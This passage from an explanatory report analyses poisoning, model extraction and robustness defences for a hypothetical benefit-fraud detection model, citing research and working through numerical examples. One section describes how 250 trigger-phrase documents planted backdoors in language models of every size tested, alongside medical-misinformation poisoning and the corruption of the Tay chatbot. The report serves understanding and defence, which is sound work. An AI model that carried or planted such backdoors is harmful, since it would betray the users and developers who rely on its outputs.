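false claims. The formula has the same form as Barreno and colleagues' result for the detector with a fixed radius, with the 800 legitimate changed-account claims in place of the *N* honest points. Each further reduction costs more than the last.

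An obvious objection is that anyone who can get 9,000 false claims paid without being caught hardly needs to poison the model. For the fraudster in the previous section, each claim was worth 13.5 and doing without the new account cost him 3. Erasing the weight would therefore save him 3 on each later claim, but each poisoned claim that was paid would already have earned him several times that.

Poisoning the training data is also harder than the calculation assumes. The agency flags every claim with a changed account and no wage record, so the ring would have to get 1,000 false claims past human investigators. If the investigators catch 200 of them and the agency labels those as fraud, the odds are 400/1,600, which is still 0.25, and the weight does not change. If they catch more than 200, the weight rises, and the model gives the ring's own claims higher fraud scores than before the attack.

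### When poisoning still pays

The objection is strong when the attacker is an outsider who can only submit false claims, but much weaker when the attacker can change labels, as the table shows. In every row, the other 9,000 claims are unchanged.

| What happens to the changed-account claims | Labelled fraudulent | Labelled legitimate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 2.5 |
| Ring adds 1,000 undetected false claims | 200 | 1,800 | 1.7 |
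| Ring adds 9,000 undetected false claims | 200 | 9,800 | 0 |
| Insider relabels 100 frauds as legitimate | 100 | 900 | 1.7 |
| Insider relabels 180 frauds as legitimate | 20 | 980 | 0 |
| Provider adds 600 honest claims | 200 | 1,400 | 1.9 |

Relabelling 100 cases does as much as adding 1,000 false claims, and relabelling 180 does as much as adding 9,000. An insider needs far fewer changes because each case he relabels removes one of the scarce examples of fraud as well as adding an example of honesty. A single corrupt investigator is unlikely to handle 180 of the 200 cases, but someone who can edit the database could change them all.

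The last row involves no fraud. Suppose the dishonest provider from the earlier table persuades 600 honest new clients to open new bank accounts before they file. If the agency investigates these claims, it will correctly find them legitimate. But the provider has lowered the weight for the padded claims it plans to file later. A search for wrong labels would find nothing, because every label is right.

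Poisoning also takes fewer false claims when the target is a small group. If only 40 past claims share some unusual feature, and 8 of them were fraudulent, the feature gets the same weight of 2.5. But 40 undetected false claims would now reduce it to 1.7, and 360 would erase it. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on such subpopulations, including in tabular data, and also report that the number of poisoned records needed is proportional to the size of the group. They cite a proof that, in general, no defence can rule these attacks out.

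Finally, poisoning can be a by-product of ordinary fraud. A fraudster who gets a false claim past the model has already been paid for it. If the agency then retrains the model on that claim as an example of an honest one, this may help him get later false claims through without any extra effort.

### Why fraud labels are exposed

An agency does not know the true label of most claims it pays. It learns whether a claim was false by investigating it, and it mainly investigates claims that its model or staff have already flagged as suspicious. Researchers call these labels selective, because an earlier decision determines which claims get one.

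The agency can train on the investigated claims alone, as Rotterdam did. The model then learns little about claims that nobody suspected, and a type of fraud that is never investigated never appears in the data. To influence this model, a poisoner needs claims that look suspicious enough to prompt an investigation that then clears them, and honest claims with suspicious features do this best.

Alternatively, the agency can label every claim legitimate unless somebody has found it to be false. The calculation with 10,000 claims assumes this method. It gives the agency far more data, but each undetected fraud then trains the model to treat similar claims as legitimate.

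The damage can happen without a poisoner. Suppose the next year brings another 1,000 claims with changed accounts. Again 200 are false, but investigators are short of time and find only 100. The other 100 go into the records as legitimate. If the agency retrains on that year's claims, and the figures for unchanged accounts are the same as before, the weight comes out at 1.7. With a lower weight, the model flags fewer of these claims, so investigators find fewer frauds among them, and the next weight may be lower still.

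The records in this case show 100 fraudulent claims and 900 legitimate ones, as they would if an insider had relabelled 100 frauds. An agency can't tell from the totals whether it has a dishonest employee or too few investigators. Checking a random sample of claims would give it labels that don't depend on the model's earlier decisions.

### Thirty bank customers

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) report what they believe is the first study of poisoning in fraud detection. They used about a million real transfers from one Italian bank, split into sets from 2012–13 and 2014–15. Most of the frauds were artificial, because the bank's data contained too few real ones.

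Each simulation covers two months and begins with the attacker in control of 30 customers' accounts. He imitates each customer's habits, tests planned transfers on his own model, and submits only those the model classifies as legitimate. When the bank accepts a fraudulent transfer, it adds the transfer to its training data as legitimate. The bank retrains every week or every two weeks, and the attacker then tries for larger sums. If the bank flags one of his transfers, it protects that customer from then on.

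The white-box attacker has an exact copy of the bank's model. The grey-box attacker knows which features it uses and when the bank retrains it. The black-box attacker knows neither, but he can see his victims' past transfers and builds his own model from the same bank's 2012–13 data. Paladini and colleagues concede that such data would be hard for an attacker to get.

They tested six fraud detection systems and three attack strategies. The table gives the average amount stolen, in thousands of euros, under the greediest strategy with retraining every two weeks. The last two columns show the result with their countermeasure in place.

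| System | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Black-box, defended | White-box, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 239 | 372 | 871 | 36 | 361 |
| Support vector machine | 350 | 305 | 1,029 | 31 | 162 |
| Neural network | 273 | 310 | 488 | 151 | 375 |
| XGBoost | 265 | 190 | 468 | 0 | 146 |
| Random forest | 65 | 105 | 347 | 4 | 127 |
| Random forest with anomaly detector | 63 | 60 | 280 | 55 | 210 |

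The bank never caught the white-box attacker, who had full knowledge of the system, because he submitted only transfers that his copy of the model had already passed. Knowing the features and the retraining schedule brought no consistent gain over the black-box attack. Across all strategies, the undefended systems eventually protected between 53% and 91% of victims from the two less informed attackers, but these attackers still stole between about €42,000 and €388,000.

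The study can't show how much of this money the attacker gained through poisoning, because every simulated bank retrained its model, leaving no bank without retraining for comparison. Much of the theft would probably have happened anyway. The attacker planned to raise the amounts over time. The systems also compared each transfer with the customer's history, so a fraudulent transfer that the bank accepted could make the next, larger one look normal even if the bank never retrained. The accepted frauds made up only about 0.01% to 0.04% of all transactions.

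The comparison between the two retraining schedules comes closest to testing this. If retraining on poisoned data caused most of the losses, one might expect the schedule to matter. Paladini and colleagues found no substantial difference overall. The exception was the neural network under white-box attack, where losses with weekly retraining were between about €729,000 and €914,000, almost double those with the slower schedule. The study is therefore good evidence that a patient attacker can steal from a bank that retrains its model automatically, but much weaker evidence that the attacker succeeds by corrupting the model.

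To prepare the model for the attack in advance, the bank takes random legitimate transfers, keeps their amounts and times, and changes details that a thief could not easily match, such as the recipient's account and the internet connection. It labels the altered transfers that its model wrongly passes as fraud and retrains the model with them. This mainly helped the systems catch the attacker's first attempts. Once a fraudulent transfer had got through, later ones were still hard to catch.

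For the random forest with an anomaly detector, the defence sometimes increased the amount stolen. Under the most cautious black-box strategy, losses rose from €46,622 to €61,491. The paper's introduction mistakenly describes this 31.89% increase as a reduction. The defence also raised false alarms by 13% to 83%, in systems where roughly four out of five flagged transfers, or more, were already legitimate. A benefit agency that adopted it would have to take into account the harm of wrongly suspecting more honest claimants.

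### Why 250 documents can corrupt a language model

The share of poisoned data mattered much less in one recent study. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. Each began with ordinary writing, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

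The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues conclude that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model, where increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

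They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

The number 250 does not apply to the agency's fraud model. In the weight calculation, the ring needed thousands of false claims because 800 legitimate claims already had changed accounts. A made-up trigger phrase appears in almost no clean documents, so adding more clean text does not contradict what the model has learned about the phrase. This probably explains part of the result. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution.

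A claimant also has less control over the training data than someone who poisons a language model, who writes both the trigger and the gibberish that is supposed to follow it and can put the text on a public web page. The claimant writes only the claim, the agency supplies the label, and each claim needs an identity. Among 10,000 past claims, 250 poisoned ones would be 2.5% of the data, more than 15,000 times the share that was enough for the largest language models.

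A similar result could still hold for a fraud model with many detailed features. If one of its fields had a value that almost never occurs, an attacker could use that value as a trigger, and few honest claims would counteract the poisoned examples. Models built from decision trees can also be backdoored. Vassilev and colleagues cite Severi and colleagues, who planted backdoors in malware classifiers, including random forests, without controlling the labels. Nobody in the work described here has tried this on a fraud model.

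### One-thousandth of one percent

Linda Miller's *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection That No One in Government Is Preparing For* describes a study in which poisoning "as little as one-thousandth of one percent" of the training data meaningfully degraded a model's performance. Miller writes about fraud models throughout but does not name the study.

The figure matches a result from medicine. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large collection of text that developers use to train language models, by replacing 0.001% of its tokens (words or pieces of words) with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors. Miller may have had this study in mind, but it did not involve fraud, claims or a classifier.

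For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 0.001% of the text would be 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,500 documents as long as their poisoned ones, but for an agency with 10,000 past claims, it would be a tenth of a claim. The 0.001% figure is a reason to worry about language models that learn from the open web, but it doesn't estimate how much poisoned data a fraud model can tolerate.

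### Poisoning on record

Vassilev and colleagues list three cases of poisoning outside the laboratory, and none of them involves a public fraud model. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third case, somebody caused VirusTotal, a service that pools information about malicious files, to misclassify a family of ransomware by submitting many similar samples of it.

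All three systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. An agency that retrains once a year on claims it has reviewed gives a poisoner fewer chances, although one that retrains automatically on every claim it has paid is closer to Gmail's position. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The lack of a public case is consistent with that view, but also with attacks that nobody noticed, since a false claim filed to poison the model looks the same in the records as any other fraud the agency missed.

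## Model extraction: what a system's answers reveal

Model extraction means using a model's answers to reconstruct the model or its decision boundary, which is the line between the cases the model flags and those it passes. A fraudster who guesses the agency's weights can check his guess by filing claims and studying the replies.

People do this for different reasons. Someone who wants to copy a model needs the copy to answer like the original on all sorts of cases. A fraudster who wants to evade it needs only the stretch of boundary near the claim he hopes to file. Others want to learn about the people whose records trained the model. Membership inference is working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, and model inversion is working back from the model to what the records look like. (Papers on extraction often call each question put to a model a "membership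 query", which has nothing to do with membership inference.)

*BarkBeetle* (2025) distinguishes copies that behave like the original on every input, copies that closely imitate it, and copies that match only its accuracy at the task. The usual measure of imitation is fidelity, the share of cases on which the copy and the original agree. High fidelity can mean little in fraud detection. If the agency flags 5 claims in 100, a copy that passes every claim has 95% fidelity but is useless to a fraudster.

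### Finding a cheap way through

In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs to find a low-cost case that a classifier will pass. The attacker starts with one case that the classifier flags and one that it passes. He can submit any other case but sees only the classifier's decision, and he knows what each change would cost him. He does not have to learn the whole model. He succeeds if he finds a passing case at or near the lowest possible cost, and if the number of queries grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the size of the problem.

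For classifiers that add up weighted features, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can evade detection at a cost as close to the minimum as he likes, provided the features vary continuously. He changes a flagged case one feature at a time to match a case that passes. When the decision flips, he knows that the last feature he changed matters. From a case close to the boundary, he then measures how far he must move each of the other features to flip the decision again; the shorter the distance, the larger the feature's weight. Finally, he returns to the case he wanted to submit and changes only the feature that lowers the score most per unit of cost.

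For the fraudulent claim that scored 4.95, that feature is the address. At the costs used earlier, removing a shared address lowers the score by 0.8 points per unit of cost, against 0.67 for the bank account and 0.1 for the amount. But he would have to remove 3.7 other claims from the address, and it has only two. The proof assumes that features have no such limits, so it doesn't directly apply to the agency's model.

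Yes-or-no features are harder. Lowd and Meek showed that even deciding whether such a feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But the attacker can manage without knowing this. He starts from the passing case and removes its differences from the case he wants, or replaces two differences with one, provided the result still passes. If all changes are equally difficult, he ends up with at most twice as many as necessary.

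Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the attack took a median of 261,000 queries against a naive Bayes filter and 119,000 against the other. With 1,000 random words, the median for the second filter fell to 9,000. The disguised messages never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes. These figures leave out the 16% to 28% of runs in which the attacker never found a first word that flipped the decision. A spammer with a test account can send enough messages for this attack, but nobody could file enough benefit claims to use it against a fraud detector.

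### Solving for the weights

Far fewer queries are enough if the model returns a number as well as a decision. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied commercial services that let customers query a model over the internet. Most of them returned a confidence value, such as a 91% probability of fraud. In logistic regression, the probability *p* comes from a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, and anyone can reverse the calculation:

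weighted sum + constant = ln( *p* / (1 − *p*) )

Each answer is therefore one linear equation. A model with *d* features has *d* weights and a constant, so *d* + 1 suitable queries reveal all of them.

Suppose the fictional agency told claimants their exact scores. The attacker knows the four features but doesn't know their weights or whether the formula includes a constant, so he has five unknowns and needs five claims.

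| Claim (account, address, share of maximum, wage record) | Score | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | Starting point |
| (1, 0, 0.4, 0) | 2.6 | Account: 2.6 − 0.6 = 2.0 |
| (0, 1, 0.4, 0) | 1.4 | Address: 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 0.8, 0) | 1.2 | Share: (1.2 − 0.6) / 0.4 = 1.5 |
| (0, 0, 0.4, 1) | −1.9 | Wage record: −1.9 − 0.6 = −2.5 |

The first score now gives the constant, 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0. The claims must be independent, which here means they must vary every feature. Five claims that differed only in the amount would reveal only the weight on the amount. The agency flags the second claim and passes the third, so the threshold lies above 1.4 and no higher than 2.6. A fraud ring that cannot produce wage records could not file the last claim, but it also would not need the weight that claim reveals.

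Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy logistic regression models, and never more than 113. The copies agreed with the originals on every case tested. On Amazon's service, copying a model that predicted people's incomes took 1,485 queries and about two and a half minutes, and cost 15 cents. The researchers had trained all the target models in their own accounts, and none was a fraud model. In a test on similar models with several classes, rounding the confidence values to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did much better than an attack that used only the model's decisions, without confidence values.

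Copying a decision tree takes another method, because its scores change in jumps. Each case ends at a "leaf" of the tree, and the confidence value often differs from leaf to leaf, so an attacker can change one feature at a time and see when the case reaches a new leaf. Tramèr and colleagues copied a tree with 318 leaves, trained on US tax data, in 101,057 queries. When the service accepted incomplete cases, 29,609 queries were enough. *TrEEStealer* (2026) points out that a service can easily remove this shortcut by refusing incomplete cases, and that few researchers have studied query attacks on trees. Its own attack and the one in *BarkBeetle* target the computer that runs the tree, by observing traces of the computation or by causing faults. A claimant has no access to that computer, though a contractor who runs the agency's servers might.

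### When the only answers are "paid" and "flagged"

Even if the attacker can't see the scores, he can find the boundary by repeated halving. Suppose he files claims with an old bank account, one other claim at the address and no wage record. Each claim scores 0.8 + 1.5*s*, so the agency flags those with *s* of 0.8 or more. He starts with a value of *s* in the middle of its range.

| Query | Share of maximum claimed | Answer | The boundary lies between |
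|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Paid | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Paid | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Flagged | 0.75 and 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.813 | Flagged | 0.75 and 0.813 |
| 5 | 0.781 | Paid | 0.781 and 0.813 |
| 6 | 0.797 | Paid | 0.797 and 0.813 |
| 7 | 0.805 | Flagged | 0.797 and 0.805 |

Seven halvings divide the range by 2⁷ = 128, which locates the boundary to within a hundredth.

This gives him one point on the boundary but none of the weights. If he repeats the search with two other claims at the address, he finds the boundary at about 0.27, so one more claim at the address counts as much as 53% of the maximum benefit. Decisions alone can reveal only ratios like this, because multiplying all the weights and the threshold by ten would not change any decision.

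Evading the model can take much less work than this. With an old account and no other claims at the address, a claim for the maximum scores only 1.5, so a fraudster who can arrange both will get through on the first attempt. The search is more useful to a ring that has few addresses and wants to know how much it can claim from each.

In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average when the models returned only decisions, 50 times as many as the equation-solving method. Another method trained a copy, queried the original model on the cases where the copy's predictions were least certain, and retrained the copy on the answers. It used 827 queries on average and produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of cases.

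### What a query costs

At an agency, each query is a filed claim and requires an identity. If the agency takes two weeks to answer, the seven queries take 14 weeks, because the attacker needs each answer before he can choose the next amount. He can save time by filing several claims at once for evenly spaced amounts, then searching between the highest claim paid and the lowest one flagged.

| Claims filed at once | Rounds | Total claims | Weeks |
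|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 | 6 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 2 |

Ninety-nine claims that arrive together and differ only in amount would be conspicuous. Nine at a time might not be, and an organised ring could obtain 18 identities. The ring also recovers some of its money, because the agency pays four of the claims in the seven-query search. But the ring has to find a suitable address for each claim, and the three flagged claims go to investigators.

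Repeating the experiments by filing 2,050 claims one after another would take an attacker 79 years. He could run many of the searches side by side, but he would still need 2,050 identities. The models in the experiments had 40 features on average, so copying the agency's four-feature model would take far fewer claims.

The dishonest provider with 600 clients avoids most of these costs, but it can't choose its clients' circumstances, so it has to learn from whatever claims they bring. Lowd and Meek left open how much an attacker can learn by watching a system's answers without submitting queries of his own.

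### Misleading answers

The searches so far assume that every answer comes straight from the model. At a real agency, a random check or a neighbour's tip may send investigators a claim that the model passed. An investigator may also clear a flagged claim so quickly that the claimant never hears of the review. Suppose one answer in ten is misleading in these ways. All seven answers are then right in only 0.9⁷ = 48% of searches. If the attacker files each claim three times and takes the majority answer, this rises to 82%, but he needs 21 identities.

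The model may also change during the search. Suppose the agency retrains it after the third answer, and the weight on shared addresses rises from 0.8 to 0.95. The boundary drops from 80% of the maximum to 70%, which is below the range he is still searching. The agency flags his four remaining claims, so he concludes that the boundary lies just above 75%. He then files for 75%, which the agency paid before, and the new model flags it. If he had stopped after his first answer and claimed 50%, his claim would have passed under both models.

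Noise and retraining therefore hinder someone who wants an accurate copy more than someone who is content to stay well below the boundary. Lowd and Meek listed both as open questions, and asked whether knowledge that defeats a classifier today would be "of any use tomorrow".

### What explanations add

An explanation of a decision can reveal more than the decision. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied explanations that show a model's gradient. The gradient of the agency's score is its list of four weights, so explaining a single decision this way would reveal all of them.

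Milli and colleagues tested this on models that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Copying the simplest model took one query with a gradient, compared with 784 without. Copying a small neural network to 95% accuracy took 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For larger networks trained on photographs, gradients reduced the number of queries only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, as some explanation tools do, gave practically no protection.

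A counterfactual explanation describes a similar case that would have received the other answer, such as "you would have got the loan with a higher income". In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* (2020), Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs used such explanations to copy neural networks trained on records of income, criminal reoffending and credit card default. The attacker trained each copy on the cases he submitted and the counterfactuals he got back. The copies' fidelity, or agreement with the original models, was about 90% or more with 250 queries and 93% to 98% with 1,000. When the attacker knew nothing about how the training data was distributed and made up cases at random, the copy of the income model reached only about 85%.

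The comparison with ordinary extraction makes this attack look better than it is. Without explanations, the copy of the income model reached a fidelity of 81% after 8,059 queries and classified people's incomes correctly 76% of the time. About 76% of the people in that data earn 50,000 dollars or less, so the copy may have given everyone that answer. If so, a copy can reach 81% fidelity without learning anything, and 85% is only a small improvement. The results above 90% are more convincing.

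*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) presents a way to copy tree models exactly. The attacker submits the case at the centre of a region and asks for the nearest case in that region that gets a different answer. This shows where the model divides the region, so the attacker splits it there and repeats the process in each part until no part contains a case with a different answer. The method copied single trees with far fewer queries than the 2016 attack. It also copied random forests, which Tramèr and colleagues had suspected would be harder to extract but had not tested.

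Guaranteeing an exact copy can take many queries. Khouna and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 511 for a model with four features and three cut-offs on each, and about 2.1 million for one with ten such features. They tested forests on only one dataset, which had five features. The attacker must also receive the nearest counterfactual within a region he has chosen every time he asks, a service that benefit agencies don't offer.

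*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks that use explanations, warns that each result depends on its study's threat model and that the figures don't form a single ranking. It still reports Milli and colleagues' tenfold to hundredfold reduction in queries as representative of attacks that use gradients.

### How much a letter gives away

None of these studies used letters from a public agency, and Milli and colleagues describe their source of explanations as hypothetical. A letter may still reveal something, depending on what it states. For example, a claimant might have an old account, one other claim at her address, no wage record and a claim for 90% of the maximum. She would score 2.15, and the agency would flag her.

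| What the agency tells her | What it reveals about the model |
|---|---|
| Her claim is under review | Her score has reached the threshold |
| She must send proof of her address | The address may count |
| Her income is over the legal limit | Probably nothing, since the limit is public |
| Her score is 2.15 | One equation in five unknowns |
| A claim for just under 80% would have passed | The point on the boundary that took seven queries to find |
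| The gradient of her score | All four weights |

A refusal would normally resemble the third row. The agency's model only selects claims for review, so an official who refuses one has to cite a legal ground, such as income or residence, rather than a fraud score. Having a new bank account, for example, does not make anyone legally ineligible. Sometimes a legal ground is also a feature of the model, as when a letter states that the agency could not confirm the claimant's employment. This suggests that wage records matter, but a fraudster could have guessed that.

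Requests for documents may reveal more than refusals do. If everyone with a new account has to send a bank statement and nobody else does, a provider with hundreds of clients will soon notice. The provider then learns which features count, but not how much. The results on gradients and counterfactuals would apply to an agency only if it told claimants what had raised their scores or what change would have lowered them.

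### The people in the training data

Extraction can also be a first step towards exposing private data. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. Earlier researchers had shown how to invert such a model by searching for the image it most confidently assigns to a given person. This took about 20,600 queries for one face, or some 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues first copied the model with 41,216 queries. They then recovered all 40 faces by inverting the copy on their own computer, which required no further queries to the original.

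The attack worked because each class in the model was one person, whereas the "suspicious" class in a fraud model covers thousands of people. Inverting the four-feature model would produce the claim with the highest possible score, one with a new account, a crowded address, the full benefit and no wage record. That claim shows which feature values the model scores highest, but it doesn't necessarily match anyone in the agency's files.

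Membership inference is also hard against a model this simple. The attack usually relies on a model being more confident about the cases it was trained on, but four weights learned from thousands of claims contain almost no information about any single claim. In the earlier example with 10,000 past claims, 200 of the claims with changed accounts were fraudulent. Leaving one of those 200 out of the training data would lower the weight for a changed account, 2.5, by only 0.005.

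More complex models can retain much more. Some keep actual training records as part of their formula, and Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable versions of the handwritten digits stored in one such model. Khouna and colleagues cite 2024 research that reconstructed training data from random forests.

The way an agency chose its training data determines what membership in it would reveal. If the agency trains on all claims, an attacker learns only that someone once applied for a benefit. Rotterdam trained its model on people it had already investigated, so anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the data would know the city had investigated her for fraud.

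## Robustness: defences and how to test them

Robustness is how well a model keeps its performance under a stated threat model. The fictional agency's model withstands the fraudster whose claim scored 4.95 if he can change only his address, but not if he can also return to his old bank account and bring the score down to 1.35. The agency therefore learns very little from a supplier who calls a model "robust" without describing the attacker.

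Researchers usually report either the attack success rate, the share of altered cases that fool the model, or robust accuracy, the share it still gets right. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that the two add up to 100% only if the attack starts from cases the model had classified correctly. Suppose the agency's model catches 950 of 1,000 fraudulent claims, and an attack then gets 190 of those 950 past it. The attack success rate is 20%, but the model now misses 24% of the 1,000 claims.

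### One extra point for a missing wage record

The agency could catch the evading claim by adding 1.0 point to the score of every claim without a wage record. The score of the claim (0, 0, 0.9, 0) would rise from 1.35 to 2.35. But an honest woman who lives alone, has lost her job and is entitled to 90% of the maximum would get the same score. Her claim has the same four numbers, so no choice of weights and threshold can separate the two.

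The fraudster can also adapt to the new rule by asking for less.

| Claim with an old account, an unshared address and no wage record | Original score | With the extra point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the maximum | 1.35, passed | 2.35, flagged |
| 70% of the maximum | 1.05, passed | 2.05, flagged |
| 60% of the maximum | 0.90, passed | 1.90, passed |

At the costs used earlier, going down to 60% costs him another 4.5. The extra point therefore cuts his profit from 8.5 to 4, but does not stop him. To avoid a review in the same way, the honest woman would have to give up a third of her money.

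Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many of the newly flagged claims are false. If 20 of every 1,000 are false, the agency investigates 49 honest people for each fraudster it catches. If 500 are false, it investigates one honest person per fraudster. The agency can't work out the share from its own records, because a false claim that passed is probably still recorded as honest.

Vassilev and colleagues report a trade-off throughout the field, in which models optimised for robustness may be less accurate and treat groups less fairly. They recommend looking first for changes that improve one property without harming another. When no such changes remain, somebody has to decide which property matters more.

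### Training on attacked cases

Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning process. Mądry and colleagues write it as a min-max problem:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The part after "min over *θ*" is the worst-case risk defined earlier. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging change in *S*, the set of changes he can make. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing the learned numbers *θ* to minimise that damage.

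In practice, training alternates between attacking the model and adjusting it. The program attacks each case in a batch using the current model, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts *θ* to reduce the loss on the altered cases. It then attacks the next batch using the adjusted model. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, where the gradient at the worst altered case can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, but in the experiments the loss on attacked cases fell steadily.

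On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, a normally trained network classified 95.2% of unaltered images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, more than doubling the error rate, but the network still classified 45.8% correctly under the strongest attack tried. On handwritten digits, a much easier task, the adversarially trained network scored 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

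The attack used in training also has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained with large one-step changes, the network learned to recognise those particular changes and had no resistance to an attack with many steps. But training against a seven-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training. The model must be large enough, too. Small networks trained against the strong attack assigned every image to the same class, which suggests that this training may work poorly for a score with only four weights.

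To train its model this way, the agency would replace each past fraudulent claim with the version the fraudster would file to evade the current model, and leave honest claims unchanged. The claim (1, 2, 0.9, 0) would become (0, 0, 0.9, 0), still labelled fraudulent. Changed accounts and shared addresses would then look less suspicious, and a missing wage record would look more suspicious. The effect would be similar to that of the extra point, including for the honest woman. This training would protect the agency against evasion within the chosen *S*, but not against poisoning or extraction.

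### Proofs for a limited set of changes

A model that withstands every attack in a test may still fail against a better one. A certified bound rules this out for a stated set of changes, because it comes with a proof that none of them alters the model's answer.

The fictional agency can prove whether an attack could succeed by scoring all 60 possible versions of the fraudster's claim. If he can change only the address, the lowest score is 3.35, so no attack of that kind can succeed. Formal verification seeks similar proofs for neural networks, using logic solvers and related methods instead of scoring every version. Vassilev and colleagues consider it promising but computationally demanding, hard to apply to large models, and limited in the kinds of calculation it can handle.

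Randomised smoothing works on larger models. It adds random noise to many copies of a case, asks the model about each, and returns the most common answer. With two classes, that answer cannot change within

guaranteed distance = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the bell-curve function used earlier. If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 90%, the distance is 0.64. This does not cover a fraudster who goes back to his old account, since that changes a feature by 1. More noise can extend the guarantee but also blurs the differences between cases, which costs accuracy. It usually certifies only some of the test cases.

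Each of these proofs, or certificates, covers one case and one set of changes, and gives no guarantee against an attacker who can make other changes. The proofs are therefore consistent with the statement by Vassilev and colleagues that widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind found in cryptography. Researchers have also begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve.

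### Defences around the model

Input validation rejects or corrects records that break a rule or contain extreme values. It would stop the impossible claim (0.5, 1.5, 0.4, 0.5) but not (0, 0, 0.9, 0), which is an ordinary claim. It can also reject or wrongly alter the records of honest people in unusual circumstances, such as someone who lives in a hostel with 30 other claimants.

Ensembles combine several models, so a change designed to fool one may fail against the others. They take more computing power to run, and models trained on the same records often share weak points.

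An ensemble can also limit poisoning if each model learns from different data. Suppose the agency divides its 10,000 past claims among 101 models using a fixed rule that depends only on the claim itself. Each added claim can then affect only one model. If 80 models vote to flag a new claim and 21 vote to pass it, 29 poisoned claims cannot change the result, whatever they contain. Vassilev and colleagues list such methods among the certified defences. However, the ensemble would be less accurate, because each model would learn from about 99 claims, of which only about four were fraudulent.

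Other checks try to remove poisoned records before training. One method excludes a record if adding it makes the model less accurate. With 10,000 claims, this could mean retraining thousands of times, and it might still miss a patient attacker because each false record may have little effect. In the earlier calculation, 1,000 false claims lowered the weight on changed accounts from 2.5 to 1.7, but one alone would lower it by only about 0.001. Searching for outliers works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data, but it may also remove rare, honest cases. Neither check would flag the dishonest provider's 600 honest clients.

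For backdoors, defenders can try to reconstruct the trigger or inspect the finished model. Most of these methods were developed for image networks with a fixed trigger. One requires training thousands of additional models for comparison.

Query monitoring is a defence against model extraction and trial-and-error evasion. The agency might limit the number of claims from one source or look for claims that differ in only one feature. This would expose someone who files 99 claims for evenly spaced amounts, but probably not a ring that spreads seven claims across seven identities. It would also cast suspicion on honest advisers with many similar clients. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around such controls.

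Differential privacy protects the people in the training data by limiting how much any one record can affect the result. It makes the model somewhat less accurate and doesn't prevent anyone from copying it.

The agency can also rely more on features that the claimant does not control, such as the wage record. This protects against evasion however much the claimant knows about the detection system, but the agency has to get the information from someone else, and honest claimants are harmed when their employers file late. An identity thief may even benefit, since he can choose a victim who has a wage record.

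### How published defences fell

Many defences seemed to work until someone designed an attack specifically for them. Vassilev and colleagues describe several cases, including Carlini and Wagner's 2017 bypass of ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Later work showed that detecting adversarial examples is as hard as classifying them correctly.

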